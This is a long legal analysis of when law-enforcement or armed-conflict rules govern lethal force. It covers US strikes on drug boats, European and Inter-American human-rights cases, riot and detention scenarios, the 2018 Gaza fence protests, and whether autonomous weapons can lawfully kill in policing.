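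Where there is no armed conflict, law-enforcement rules govern the use of force, and they include well-developed practice for stopping boats. Warships may board a vessel that has no nationality. The US Navy's handbook describes when crews on counterdrug operations may fire warning shots or disabling fire, and Just Security reports that the handbook reserves lethal force for self-defence. A coastguard crew could order a smuggler to stop, shoot out his engines if he refused, and arrest him.

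Classification also affects how lawyers describe the attack of 2 September 2025. The first strike left two of the eleven people aboard alive, and a second strike killed them. Some members of Congress who saw the video said the two had no weapons and had waved their arms from the capsized wreckage. In an armed conflict, shipwrecked people are hors de combat (out of the fight), so deliberately killing them could be a war crime. Just Security argues that no war crime took place, because there was no armed conflict, but that all eleven killings violated human rights law and may be murder under national law. Under law-enforcement rules, the first strike needed justification just as much as the second, although public debate concentrated on the second.

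Later US operations against Venezuela, including the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro, did start an international armed conflict, according to Just Security. But a war with Venezuela would not turn people on the boats, such as a drug smuggler or a passenger from Trinidad, into members of Venezuela's armed forces.

The question has reached US courts, but mostly indirectly. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Burnley v. United States* describes a suit by the families of Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, two Trinidadians who died with four others in a strike on 14 October 2025. The families say the men had been fishing and farming in Venezuela and were going home. Their complaint closely follows the law-enforcement standard. It alleges that neither man posed a "concrete, specific, and imminent threat" and that means short of lethal force were available, as quoted in OPB's *Families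 of killed men file first U.S. federal lawsuit over drug boat* (2026). The White House replied that President Trump had used "lawful authority" against "designated narcoterrorists", according to Bloomberg Government's *Family of Military Boat Strike Victims Sue Over Deaths* (2026).

In June 2026, the United States (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that no federal district was a proper venue, that the relatives lacked standing under the statute on deaths at sea, and that this statute displaced their claim under international law. The Center Square pointed out that the motion did not address whether the killings were lawful. The court could dismiss a claim on one of these grounds without deciding whether there was an armed conflict.

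A Justice Department legal opinion reportedly calls the boat strikes lawful acts in an armed conflict and says that personnel who take part are immune from prosecution. On 30 September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York rejected two of the government's grounds for withholding the opinion and ordered the government to give it to him for private review, according to Klasfeld (2026) in *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*. He found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy", according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a statement by the ACLU, one of the organisations suing for the opinion's release. *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that the parties were still arguing in late November over whether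 a privilege for presidential communications protects the opinion.

The dispute would be the same whatever weapons the United States had used. If a navy sent an autonomous weapon to patrol the same waters, its engineers could write a target profile for a fast boat with several outboard motors and no flag. The weapon might match boats to that profile without error, and every killing could still be unlawful, because the mistake would be in a legal opinion written long before the launch.

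### Does a strike abroad bring the victim under a human rights treaty?

Brehm explains that customary law also gives people a right not to be killed arbitrarily, and that it binds states even where their treaties don't apply. Whether a treaty applies therefore matters mainly for the right of the victim's family to complain. This is hardest to decide for an air strike, because the state controls neither the ground nor the victim in any ordinary sense.

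In *Banković v Belgium* (2001), relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court held that the bombing had not brought the victims within the jurisdiction of the NATO states. It rejected the argument that a state's act brings anyone it harms, anywhere in the world, within that state's jurisdiction.

*Pad v Turkey* (2007) reached the opposite conclusion on jurisdiction. Turkish helicopters had killed a group of Iranian men near the border, and the parties disagreed about whether the men had been in Turkey or Iran. Because Turkey admitted that its helicopters had fired, the Court considered the exact location unimportant and treated the deaths as within Turkey's jurisdiction, although the complaint failed on another ground. It is hard to see why fire from a helicopter should create jurisdiction when a bomb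 from an aeroplane does not.

The Court returned to the problem in *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), about the five-day war of August 2008. It held by eleven votes to six that Russia had no jurisdiction over deaths during the active fighting, because armies fighting for territory in a "context of chaos" control neither the area nor the people in it. The Court distinguished isolated and specific acts at close quarters, so a state might still have to answer to it for a soldier shooting one person, but not for an army shelling a town during active fighting.

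In its July 2025 judgment in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia*, the Court declined to extend that reasoning to Russia's attacks on Ukraine. Russia had planned the attacks over years and carried them out on a large scale to gain control over Ukrainian territory and people, which the judges considered the opposite of chaos. They found jurisdiction even over attacks on places Russia did not hold. The judgment removes much of the protection that *Georgia v Russia (II)* gave large armies, but it does not clearly cover a single counterterrorism strike by a state that does not seek to control the territory.

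The Human Rights Committee applies a broader test under the Covenant. In its view, a state has right-to-life obligations to people outside its territory if its military activities affect their lives in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". A missile strike easily meets this test. The United States, however, denies that the Covenant applies abroad.

Autonomy makes jurisdiction harder to establish on some theories and easier on others. Brehm cites Nils Melzer, a Swiss international lawyer, who argued that a state with enough control to carry out a targeted killing must respect the victim's right to life. But Melzer was writing about the deliberate killing of individually selected people. An autonomous weapon selects targets by type, and its user may never know who the victim is, so on Melzer's reasoning its strike might not create jurisdiction.

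Frederik Rosén, whom Brehm also discusses, argued that a state has jurisdiction over people its drones watch, because a drone that can watch a village for weeks and fire at any moment gives the state intense control. Brehm at first doubts that this applies to an autonomous weapon, since no person need be watching. But Rosén's argument rests on the capacity for constant surveillance and instant attack, which an autonomous weapon has whether or not anyone is watching. Some lawyers go further and argue that mass electronic surveillance alone gives a state "virtual control" over people abroad. Brehm concludes that a state must have jurisdiction over people when its machine watches them and may also kill them, under criteria they can neither know nor influence.

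That conclusion is persuasive as a view of what the law should be, but it goes beyond what the European Court has decided. The Court's decisions on isolated acts favour people whom a state's agents single out at close range, and its 2025 judgment favours the victims of a large, planned campaign. A single autonomous weapon that kills one unknown person in a remote valley fits neither description well. The Committee's test fits better, because a commander who sends such a weapon to a valley for a week can foresee that someone may die, even without knowing who.

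### Could a machine start an armed conflict by mistake?

Suppose a state at peace installs an autonomous gun on its border to stop smugglers. The engineers set its range too wide, and it kills two soldiers on patrol in the neighbouring country. An armed conflict between states can begin with the first shots, so IHL might seem to apply.

Brehm argues that it would not, relying on a study by the lawyer Djemila Carron of what triggers an international armed conflict. In Carron's view, the violence need not last or recur, but it must cause physical harm and be linked to a state's intention to engage in hostilities against another state. This intention, called *animus belligerendi*, usually appears in the instructions a state gives its agents. On this view, a pilot who bombs a country by mistake, or a soldier who fires across a border against orders, doesn't start a conflict. The ICRC agrees about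 mistakes and unauthorised acts, but other lawyers dispute this.

Carron also considers mines, which resemble an autonomous gun because the victim sets them off. Laying a mine does not start a conflict, since nobody is hurt at that point. Its later explosion may not start one either, because it may be too remote from the state's intention. Brehm extends this reasoning to autonomous weapons, arguing that if a state did not deploy the gun to fight another state, the gun cannot start an international armed conflict "on its own", and human rights law still governs the shots.

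The intent requirement helps the victims because it keeps the killings under human rights law, where the state must explain why it killed two people who threatened nobody. If the gun's mistake did start a conflict, the two soldiers would have become combatants, and the state could argue that they were lawful targets. But the requirement could also leave a wounded survivor with less protection. If the state's guards crossed the border and captured him, he would not be a prisoner of war under the Geneva Conventions, because on Carron's view those protections begin only once a conflict exists. Lawyers who reject the requirement would treat him as a prisoner of war from the moment of capture.

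Intention is also easier to infer from a machine's settings than the example suggests. If the government had programmed the gun to fire at any foreign soldier within range, those instructions would show the government's hostile intention, even if nobody was on duty that night. The neighbouring state cannot read the settings, and Brehm notes Carron's view that a state under attack may presume that the attack is intentional. If the neighbouring state responds by shelling the gun and the barracks behind it, that deliberate use of force could start a conflict even though the machine's error did not.

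A non-international armed conflict is less likely to start by accident. Under the *Tadić* test, one unintended burst of fire cannot meet the intensity requirement, and it does not show whether the victims belonged to an organised group. On Haque's view, however, a single shot at a member of such a group might be enough to start a conflict. Sasha Radin and Jason Coats examined autonomous weapons and the threshold of non-international armed conflict in a 2016 article that Brehm cites.

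Over time, autonomous weapons could make the existing indicators of armed conflict less reliable. Courts judge intensity partly by how many troops a government sends, and a government using autonomous weapons may send few. Courts judge an armed group's organisation partly by its recruits, training and headquarters, but ten people with several hundred autonomous drones could sustain attacks that once required a small army. A court that relied heavily on these indicators might find no armed conflict in a province where machines were killing people every day.

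## Which rules govern force against a riot with fighters in the crowd?

A riot is not in itself an armed conflict. The ICRC's 2011 guide notes that Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on internal conflicts, lists riots among the "internal disturbances and tensions" it does not cover. In a country at peace, only law-enforcement rules can apply to a riot. If the country is already in an armed conflict, soldiers could face a crowd that mixes people they may lawfully attack with people they may not.

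The rioters are normally civilians and keep their protection from attack. An act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it is specifically designed to support one side by harming the other, so a large riot does not qualify merely because it helps an insurgency, for example by weakening the government's hold on a city. The ICRC's 2009 guidance says that the main purpose of civil unrest is to express dissatisfaction with the authorities. One expert in Gaggioli's report allowed a rare exception for a riot that the enemy leads in order to destroy the army's equipment or distract its troops from an operation in a nearby village. Rioters may also take up arms and start a real battle.

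### Two sets of rules in one crowd

The ICRC set its riot case in the capital of a country with an internal armed conflict. More than a hundred people gather on the main street, where government troops are based, to protest against the repression of the insurgency. After soldiers use a loudspeaker to try to disperse the crowd, people start throwing rocks. Fighters take advantage of the riot and attack the soldiers with rifles.

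The vast majority of the experts favoured a "parallel approach", which applies the rules on hostilities to the fighters and law-enforcement rules to the rioters. Under this approach, soldiers may attack the fighters on sight, within IHL's limits on civilian harm, but must follow escalation-of-force procedures with the rioters.

Additional Protocol I supports treating the two groups differently. Under Article 50, a crowd of civilians keeps its civilian character even if some fighters are in it, although Article 51 does not make those fighters immune from attack because they are hiding among civilians. None of the experts would have applied hostilities rules to the whole street. Doing so would have given the soldiers little extra freedom, because IHL also forbids attacks on rioters who are not directly participating in hostilities.

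Some of the experts doubted that soldiers could follow two sets of rules in one crowd. Fighters often wear no uniform, and many armies lack snipers who could hit one person without hitting the people nearby. These experts suggested several simpler approaches. One was to apply law-enforcement rules to everyone whenever soldiers cannot tell fighters from violent civilians. Another was to order escalation of force against the whole crowd without deciding its legal basis.

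Many armies already do something similar through rules of engagement based on self-defence, under which soldiers respond to the threat a person poses and not to the person's status. Other experts considered self-defence too narrow a basis, because troops keeping order may also need to make arrests and have a duty to protect the public. Troops acting only in self-defence could drive away and leave the residents unprotected from the mob.

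The ICRC itself favours the parallel approach, but says that if soldiers cannot easily distinguish fighters from rioters, it may be appropriate to treat the whole situation as law enforcement.

This answers most of the practical objection with little military disadvantage. Under either set of rules, soldiers may shoot a fighter who is firing at them. Law-enforcement rules would protect a fighter who poses no imminent threat, such as a commander giving orders by telephone from the middle of a dense crowd. But attacking him there would often risk excessive civilian harm and so be unlawful under hostilities rules too. Law-enforcement rules also let the soldiers use tear gas, which they may not use as a method of warfare.

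If fighters and civilians directly participating in hostilities come to outnumber the other people in the street during the day, hostilities rules may then govern most of the force.

### Prisoners who riot or escape

In the ICRC's detention case, the experts agreed that guards must use graded force against captured fighters who riot or try to escape, even while other fighters are attacking from outside. Some derived this duty from human rights law. Others applied Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention, which covers escaping prisoners of war, by analogy because IHL has no such article for internal conflicts.

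Whether the duty comes from IHL or law-enforcement rules matters most once a prisoner is outside the fence. Under IHL, soldiers may attack a fighter on sight again after a successful escape, while law-enforcement rules still allow them to shoot only if he threatens life.

The experts also disagreed about when an escape succeeds. Under Article 91 of the Convention, an escape has succeeded when, for example, the prisoner has rejoined his own forces or left the territory his captors control. On that definition, a fugitive hiding in nearby woods is still protected. Others replied that Article 91 concerns only the punishment of recaptured prisoners, and that getting out of the camp is enough. They cited the ICRC's 1960 commentary on the Convention, which accepts "death-lines" that prisoners may be shot for crossing.

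The commentary supports them less than they claimed. Guards must still give the prisoner a last chance to stop, with a warning that he clearly perceives and understands. Even when all the conditions for shooting are met, the ICRC writes, "Fire may not be opened automatically". The ICRC wrote this about human sentries, but a gun that fires at anyone who crosses a camp's perimeter would do what the commentary rules out.

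In *Neira Alegría v Peru* (1995), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered a prison riot during Peru's conflict with the Shining Path, an insurgent group to which most of the prisoners belonged. The Peruvian navy had demolished the prison block, killing many inmates. The court accepted that the prisoners were armed and highly dangerous but still found the force disproportionate, noting that some of the dead would eventually have surrendered. It applied human rights law and did not mention IHL.

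One expert was surprised by the majority's position on detention. Most of the group had rejected law-enforcement rules for a fighter asleep at home, but many accepted them for a fighter in prison. This may be because guards have almost complete control over a prison, which would support the control test. But prisoners are also hors de combat (out of the fight), which explains the result without a control test.

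### What police and soldiers need before they face a crowd

In *Güleç v Turkey* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights narrowly interpreted Article 2(2)(c) of the European Convention, the exception for force used to quell a riot or insurrection.

In March 1991, gendarmes in İdil, in south-eastern Turkey, fired a machine gun from an armoured vehicle during a violent demonstration. A bullet fragment killed Ahmet Güleç, who was 15. The government said that armed members of the PKK had been in the crowd, but the Court found no evidence of this. No gendarme had a bullet wound, and nobody had found PKK weapons or cartridges at the scene.

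The Court accepted that the disorder could justify some force. It found a violation partly because the gendarmes had used a battlefield weapon, apparently because they had no truncheons, riot shields, water cannon, rubber bullets or tear gas. It considered the lack of such equipment inexcusable in a province under a state of emergency, where the authorities had every reason to expect disorder. Gaggioli notes that the Court referred to the armed conflict in the region but did not discuss IHL. Under *Güleç*, a government that expects riots can violate the right to life by failing to buy suitable equipment, even if its troops do their best with what they have.

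The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 37 (2020) sets out how states should police assemblies. Officers may never use firearms simply to disperse a crowd. They may fire only at particular individuals, and only when strictly necessary to confront an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The same limit applies to rubber-coated metal bullets. National law must not give officers a general power to "shoot for the legs". Soldiers should police assemblies only temporarily, in exceptional circumstances, and with human rights training. The committee adds that law-enforcement rules continue to govern force during peaceful assemblies when the country is in an armed conflict.

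For more detail, the committee draws on the UN human rights office's *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020), which covers weapons such as batons, pepper spray, tear gas, electroshock weapons and water cannon. Officers should not use force likely to cause more than negligible injury against people who are only resisting passively. The committee also warns that tear gas and water cannon tend to affect everyone nearby, so officers should use them only as a last resort, after giving a verbal warning and enough time for people to leave.

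The term "less-lethal" can encourage excessive force. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that officers might rely on the label and fail to ask whether they were using more force than necessary (Common Dreams, 2014).

### The Gaza fence protests

On 30 March 2018, tens of thousands of Palestinians began a series of protests near the fence between Gaza and Israel, demanding an end to Israel's blockade and the return of refugees. Many stayed near tents several hundred metres from the fence. A minority threw stones, burned tyres, cut barbed wire or flew burning kites into Israel. The Israeli government said that Hamas was directing the protests and that people had also thrown grenades and shot at soldiers. Israeli snipers fired from earth mounds on the Israeli side.

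In the *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry on the protests* (2019), a UN Human Rights Council commission found that 189 Palestinians died at the protest sites by the end of 2018, including 183 whom Israeli forces killed with live ammunition. Live fire wounded about 6,100 more. On 14 May alone, Israeli forces killed 60 people. Israeli sources reported that four soldiers were injured during the demonstrations, and there were no reports of Israeli civilian casualties. A Palestinian sniper killed an Israeli soldier in July, but outside the protest sites.

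Israeli and Palestinian human rights groups had already asked the Israeli Supreme Court to ban live fire against protesters who were not endangering anyone's life. In May 2018, three judges unanimously refused in *Yesh Din and others v. Israel Defense Forces Chief of Staff* (2018). The army said its rules of engagement required soldiers to begin with warnings and non-lethal means and, if these failed to remove an imminent danger, allowed snipers to aim at the legs of a "central rioter or central inciter".

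Both the judges and the commission had incomplete evidence. The judges never saw the classified rules, because the groups would not agree to a closed hearing where the army could explain them. The Court therefore presumed that the army had acted lawfully. The commission interviewed victims, witnesses and officials and examined thousands of documents, but Israel did not cooperate with it or let it in.

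| Question | Israeli Supreme Court | UN commission |
|---|---|---|
| What was under review? | The rules of engagement, as the army described them | All 189 deaths and more than 300 injuries |
| Which rules applied to most of the crowd? | Law-enforcement rules, as part of IHL | Law-enforcement rules, based on human rights law |
| When could soldiers use hostilities rules? | Against direct participants, such as someone holding an explosive device | Against direct participants, such as someone taking part in an armed attack |
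| What counted as an imminent danger? | A violent crowd about to break through the fence could be one | The person shot had to pose a threat that was seconds away |
| Could soldiers shoot unarmed members of armed groups? | One judge suggested that members disguised as demonstrators lose their protection | Not for membership alone |
| What was the conclusion? | No grounds to intervene | Live fire was unlawful in all but two possible cases |

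The Court and the commission both chose law-enforcement rules for most of the crowd. They disagreed mainly about what counts as an imminent threat to life under those rules, especially whether a soldier may shoot one person because of a danger the crowd as a whole creates.

Justice Hanan Melcer, who wrote the main opinion, held that such a danger could come from "a single person or from an action of masses". The fence was only about as high as a person, soldiers stood dozens of metres behind it, and Israeli towns were a few hundred metres away. If the crowd broke through, armed men could come with it. According to Just Security, Melcer seemed to accept that a breach of the fence could itself endanger life. On this reasoning, a sniper could shoot someone leading the crowd forward, even if that person was unarmed and nobody had yet crossed.

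The commission required a much closer connection between the person and the danger. An attacker must have no preparatory steps left and be near enough to succeed, so "imminent" means "a matter of seconds, not hours". The commission found that international law contains no category of "main inciters", and that the army's use of this category had weakened the requirement of an imminent threat. According to a legal analysis republished by DIPublico, the Court's idea of immediacy is also incompatible with human rights law. The Court's own president, Esther Hayut, wrote that the government's sources did not show a basis for the "main inciters" category in international law, but she voted to dismiss the petitions and left the individual shootings to later investigations.

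Israel's best argument is that if soldiers had waited until thousands of people broke through the fence, they might have had to kill many more of them, and that the army could not arrest organisers on the Gaza side. But this does not show that the person the sniper shot was about to endanger anyone. Shooting an inciter in the leg does not close a hole in the fence, and Hayut acknowledged that soldiers could arrest people who crossed. The army had also dug trenches to slow a breach. The commission's test is closer to the UN's Basic Principles, which Melcer considered irrelevant to events like these.

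The Court's reasoning also would not justify many of the shootings the commission described. For example, Fadi Abu Salmi, who had lost both legs, was sitting in a wheelchair about 300 metres from the fence when snipers shot him in the chest.

Aiming at the legs did not make the fire non-lethal. Live ammunition wounded 4,903 people in the lower limbs, which is consistent with the army's stated policy. But twelve others died from such wounds, and surgeons amputated limbs from 122 demonstrators. A shot at the legs therefore needs the same justification as any other potentially lethal shot.

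An incident on 14 May closely resembled the ICRC's riot case. In northern Gaza, a man in civilian clothes fired a rifle towards the Israeli side through the smoke of burning tyres, while a large group of demonstrators a few metres away cheered him on. Israeli forces responded with about forty minutes of tank fire and gunfire, killing 21 people. The dead included eight alleged members of armed groups, a paramedic and two children. The commission accepted that the incident may have involved direct participation in hostilities, and counted it as one of its two possible exceptions.

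Under the parallel approach, the soldiers could attack the gunman, but the people cheering him remained civilians. The army would have had to show that it did not expect civilian deaths to be excessive compared with the advantage of stopping him. Forty minutes of firing at a crowd is hard to defend on that basis, unless the soldiers were also facing other attackers.

The commission's finding on unarmed fighters is less secure. It found that at least 29 of the dead belonged to armed groups, and it could not determine whether another 18 did. It held that, in this setting, soldiers could not shoot people for their membership alone, but acknowledged that lawyers disagree. Most of the ICRC's experts would have let soldiers attack a fighter in a crowd even if he was not firing. Even if the commission was wrong about all 47, its findings on the other 142 would not change.

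Israel rejected the report, and its acting foreign minister, Yisrael Katz, called the findings the "theatre of the absurd", according to The National.

### Machines at protests

The Israeli army's equipment at the fence included a drone that released tear gas. The judgment mentions the drone only as a non-lethal means of dispersing crowds and does not suggest that it chose its own targets.

UN experts were already worried about remote-controlled weapons in policing. In 2014, Heyns asked who would be responsible if something went wrong when officers were less personally involved in using force. Two years later, he and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, wrote a report on managing assemblies. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the report recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that "require no meaningful human control".

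Heyns then drafted General Comment 37 for the Human Rights Committee. In November 2019, the members agreed that autonomous systems able to use lethal or less-lethal force were not yet available, but that the text should prohibit their use at assemblies, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019).

Under the final text, states may use remote-controlled weapons at assemblies only with great caution, and they are fully responsible for them. They must never use fully autonomous weapons for law enforcement during an assembly if these can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention.

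The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019) shows that the draft of this prohibition covered "lethal or less-lethal force". The final version mentions only lethal force, so a government might argue that it does not cover a drone that decides by itself when to release tear gas.

That argument is weak if the drone fires canisters, since a canister killed at least one person at the Gaza protests. It is stronger for a machine that sprays gas or water. Even then, an authorised official must order any dispersal, and the police must warn people and give them time to leave. The machine could release the gas only after humans had made those decisions.

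The prohibition also applies only to "law enforcement", which leaves open the case of a fighter in the crowd. An early draft addressed unarmed members of armed groups who attend an assembly. Committee member Gentian Zyberi wanted to keep the passage because he thought it was better to detain such people than to shoot them. Yuval Shany agreed that detention should come first but thought a comment on peaceful assembly was the wrong place to settle the matter. He asked whether an army could attack an enemy commander who was giving a speech at a peaceful assembly. The committee dropped the passage and referred only to civilians, who lose protection while they directly participate in hostilities.

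A government could therefore claim that an autonomous weapon aimed at fighters in a crowd was conducting hostilities rather than enforcing the law. It would still have to ensure that the weapon did not attack the people around them. The Gaza rules of engagement suggest how difficult writing a target profile for such a place would be. A sensor could easily apply "anyone within 100 metres of the fence", but the army told the Court that its rules did not allow live fire at people merely for being near the fence. A sensor cannot measure whether someone is a "central inciter", because a man shouting and waving his arms at the front of a crowd may be urging people towards the fence or telling them to go back.

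## Can an autonomous weapon meet the human rights standard for lethal force?

If law-enforcement rules clearly govern, because there is no armed conflict or because the person in front of the weapon is an ordinary civilian, an autonomous weapon could lawfully kill only as a last resort to protect life. Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. Brehm sees an extremely small role for them.

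Heyns thought the case against autonomous weapons was even stronger in policing than in war. Police have a duty to protect the public that soldiers in battle do not, and human rights law requires more personal judgment from anyone who uses force. Two years earlier, according to the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*, he had said that even a remote-controlled armed drone can hardly use the minimum force required or "assist those who need help". The UN's Basic Principles require officers to get medical aid to the injured as soon as possible, but a gun mounted on a tower cannot give first aid to someone it has shot.

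### This person, at this moment

Brehm reaches a similar conclusion in four steps:

1. Human rights law requires an individual justification for each use of lethal force.
2. An autonomous weapon applies a target profile that people wrote before they knew who would appear.
3. The state has therefore treated the person as a member of a category and has not considered them individually.
4. Outside hostilities, a human must therefore be continuously and personally engaged in every use of force.

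The first step is well supported by European cases, including several from the ceasefire line in Cyprus. In *Kakoulli v Turkey* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that soldiers could not shoot a man merely because he had crossed the line, ignored a warning and perhaps carried a weapon. In *Kallis and Androulla Panayi v Turkey* (2009), the victim was a Cypriot guard who had crossed to greet his Turkish counterpart, and his uniform did not justify the shooting either. Sensors can detect most of these features, and the makers of the Super aEgis II sentry gun reportedly hoped it would identify enemies by their uniforms.

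East Germany automated some of the killing at its border by mounting fragmentation mines on the fence and connecting them to tripwires. A former head of its border troops later told the Human Rights Committee that warning signs and high fences marked the area, and that people knew the danger. Brehm points out that supporters of autonomous sentry guns use very similar arguments. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001), the European Court condemned both the devices' "automatic and indiscriminate effect" and the categorical orders given to guards to stop anyone from crossing.

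That border existed to keep almost an entire population from leaving, so the case is less relevant to a gun guarding an arms depot. *Paşa and Erkan Erol v Turkey* (2006) is a closer comparison. Turkish forces had laid mines around their own station, and a boy who followed his sheep into the minefield lost a leg. The Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the troops, but still found a violation because a fence and warning signs were not enough to keep children off land where the village grazed its animals.

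Brehm argues that the right to life protects attackers too, so being the kind of person who might attack is not enough to justify lethal force against someone. A gun that could tell a shepherd boy from an attacker would therefore not meet the standard by that ability alone, though it would be a great improvement on a mine.

The second step is easier to challenge. A profile such as "human-shaped heat source inside the fence" clearly ignores the individual. But suppose engineers wrote a profile that copied the law, allowing the machine to fire only at someone who is about to kill, who cannot be stopped with less force, and who has been warned if there was time. A machine that could apply this profile reliably would be assessing the person in front of it. It would be following a rule that other people wrote in advance, but police officers do that too.

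Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, Israeli lawyers whose work Brehm uses, reply that a state must exercise discretion in each person's case, and that programming a weapon binds that discretion in advance. But Lieblich's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016) limits the argument to machines that lack human-like metacognition, roughly the ability to examine one's own reasoning. His objection could therefore no longer apply if machines acquired that ability.

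An argument that Brehm takes from Heyns would be harder to rebut. Whoever programs the weapon decides to kill before there is an emergency, based on a hypothetical case, but the law permits that decision only when an emergency makes it unavoidable. *McCann* gives this some support, since the European Court faulted planners whose advance assumptions had made shooting almost inevitable.

Hostilities rules allow targeting by category, so deciding in advance to use force can be lawful. Brehm accepts that a weapon may attack anything with the shape and heat signature of an enemy tank if its users tightly limit where and how long it operates. The presumption that everything matching a target profile is a lawful target weakens as the area and time grow, and it is especially doubtful if the profile fits human bodies. Even in combat, Brehm would require constant or at least frequent human control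 over each attack.

The two laws also treat error differently. Supporters of autonomous weapons in war often argue that the machines would wrongly kill fewer people, on average, than soldiers do. IHL leaves some room for this argument because it tolerates some mistaken and incidental deaths. In policing, a lower average number of wrongful deaths does not justify any particular death.

### What a better machine could fix

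In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee said that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life. It concluded that states should not develop and use them, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with that right. The committee would have had no reason to include this condition if it had thought that no machine could ever comply. The comment puts the burden of proof on the state but does not specify what would count as proof.

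Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, argues that these weapons could not meet that burden because they could not read the subtle cues that show whether a threat is real, weigh how much force is proportionate, or talk a person into giving up. Most of these claims are about what machines can do, so they can go out of date. In 2014, Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* cited roboticists who thought it highly unlikely that robots would acquire human qualities such as judgment in the foreseeable future. AI models can now describe what is happening in a video and hold a spoken conversation, so a flat claim that machines cannot interpret context or negotiate is no longer safe, although these abilities are still far short of judging a stranger's intentions in a dark street within two seconds.

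The newer report also describes a scholar's test in which an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More training data only increased the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. This is good evidence that a system can fail badly with people who behave unusually and that more data may not help, but it does not rule out that a future system could do better.

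Ali and Ramamurthy (2025), in *Humanity at the Crossroads*, argue that engineers cannot program a machine for the endless situations that police encounter. The argument works well against hand-written rules but is weaker against systems that learn from examples, which can respond to situations nobody listed. However, the designers of these systems may be unable to predict those responses, and a state that cannot predict when its weapon will fire will struggle to show that it planned to minimise lethal force.

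Human Rights Watch notes that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine. Someone who would put down a knife for an officer might freeze or run from a robot, and even a robot with excellent sensors might then treat the fear it had caused as a threat.

### What a better machine could not fix

Other objections would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch's main one is that respect for a person's dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made, and that whoever makes it must understand what a life is worth. A machine compares data with a profile and has no such understanding, so Human Rights Watch considers even a correct result an affront to the person killed.

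Human killers often fail this test too. A panicking officer may fire without thinking about the victim's life. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the officer was capable of thinking about it, and that the law of policing requires officers to use that capacity. This reply is reasonable, but it makes dignity a duty on the person who kills as well as a protection for the person killed. Brehm notes that case law on automated killing is relatively rare, so courts have had few chances to decide whether dignity alone rules it out.

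The dignity argument is hardest to defend when a machine would save lives. Heyns (2017) argued that even then, the rights to life and dignity forbid full autonomy in the use of force. He was writing mainly about war. In policing, someone who takes this view may have to accept the death of a hostage whom the machine could have saved.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, make a different argument from principle. They accept for the sake of argument that machines might follow IHL better than soldiers do, but worry that a machine would systematically use all the force the law allows. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier can spare an enemy. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom to hold back as essential to human dignity and to humanity in war.

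Shany and Shereshevsky's argument carries over to policing only in part, because law-enforcement rules already forbid most of the killings that a merciful soldier might hold back from. But an officer who could lawfully shoot a teenager with a knife may still step back and accept some danger. Designers could make a machine hold fire more often than the law requires, which would answer the worry about maximum force. However, this would not give anyone the choice at the moment of the shot that Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve.

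Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, adds that regularly handing such decisions to machines would violate the freedom of thought of the police and soldiers who used to make them, because they would lose practice in moral reasoning. Skills probably do decline without use, but that does not by itself establish a human rights violation, since police and soldiers would remain free to think what they like.

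Human Rights Watch's objection about the right to a remedy depends more on law than on technology. Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them, and an operator may be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. American law also largely protects defence contractors from being sued. Human Rights Watch concludes that there might be nobody to punish after an unlawful killing.

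This is a serious gap in criminal law, but human rights law primarily holds states responsible. *McCann* shows that a state can be in breach even when its soldiers are not at fault. A family could therefore bring a case against a state whose autonomous weapon had killed a relative, without proving that any individual was guilty. Legislators could also make commanders or manufacturers liable.

### A machine can afford to wait

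Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines feel no fear or anger and have no instinct for self-preservation that would make them shoot first. Ali and Ramamurthy list these arguments but reject them. Saxon builds a legal argument on them. An officer may shoot a suspect who is about to kill him, but if the suspect faces a machine instead, lethal force is not absolutely necessary unless he endangers people nearby, because no one's life is otherwise at risk. Saxon adds that human rights law should require a state to use an autonomous weapon if doing so could feasibly reduce the need for lethal force.

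The best argument for putting machines into police work starts from the premise, which Brehm accepts, that replacing officers with machines removes a key justification for killing. A robot can stand in a doorway for six hours while negotiators speak through it. It can try a loudspeaker, then a barrier, then a stun device, and if the suspect smashes the robot, the police have lost only equipment. It can also record everything it detects.

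But nearly all of these advantages come from keeping the officer out of danger, and none requires the machine to decide to kill. An officer who controls the robot from a van is just as safe, can wait just as long and sees the same video. The officer may still be tired or prejudiced, but has much less reason to panic. The replies therefore support sending machines and programming them to hold back, but do little to support letting them kill, because they mostly describe situations in which killing would be unnecessary.

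Another objection to the argument about records is that a state can withhold the information in them. Brehm cites reports that control centres constantly filmed the area covered by Israel's remote-controlled guns at the Gaza fence, but that the army refused to say how many Palestinians the guns had killed.

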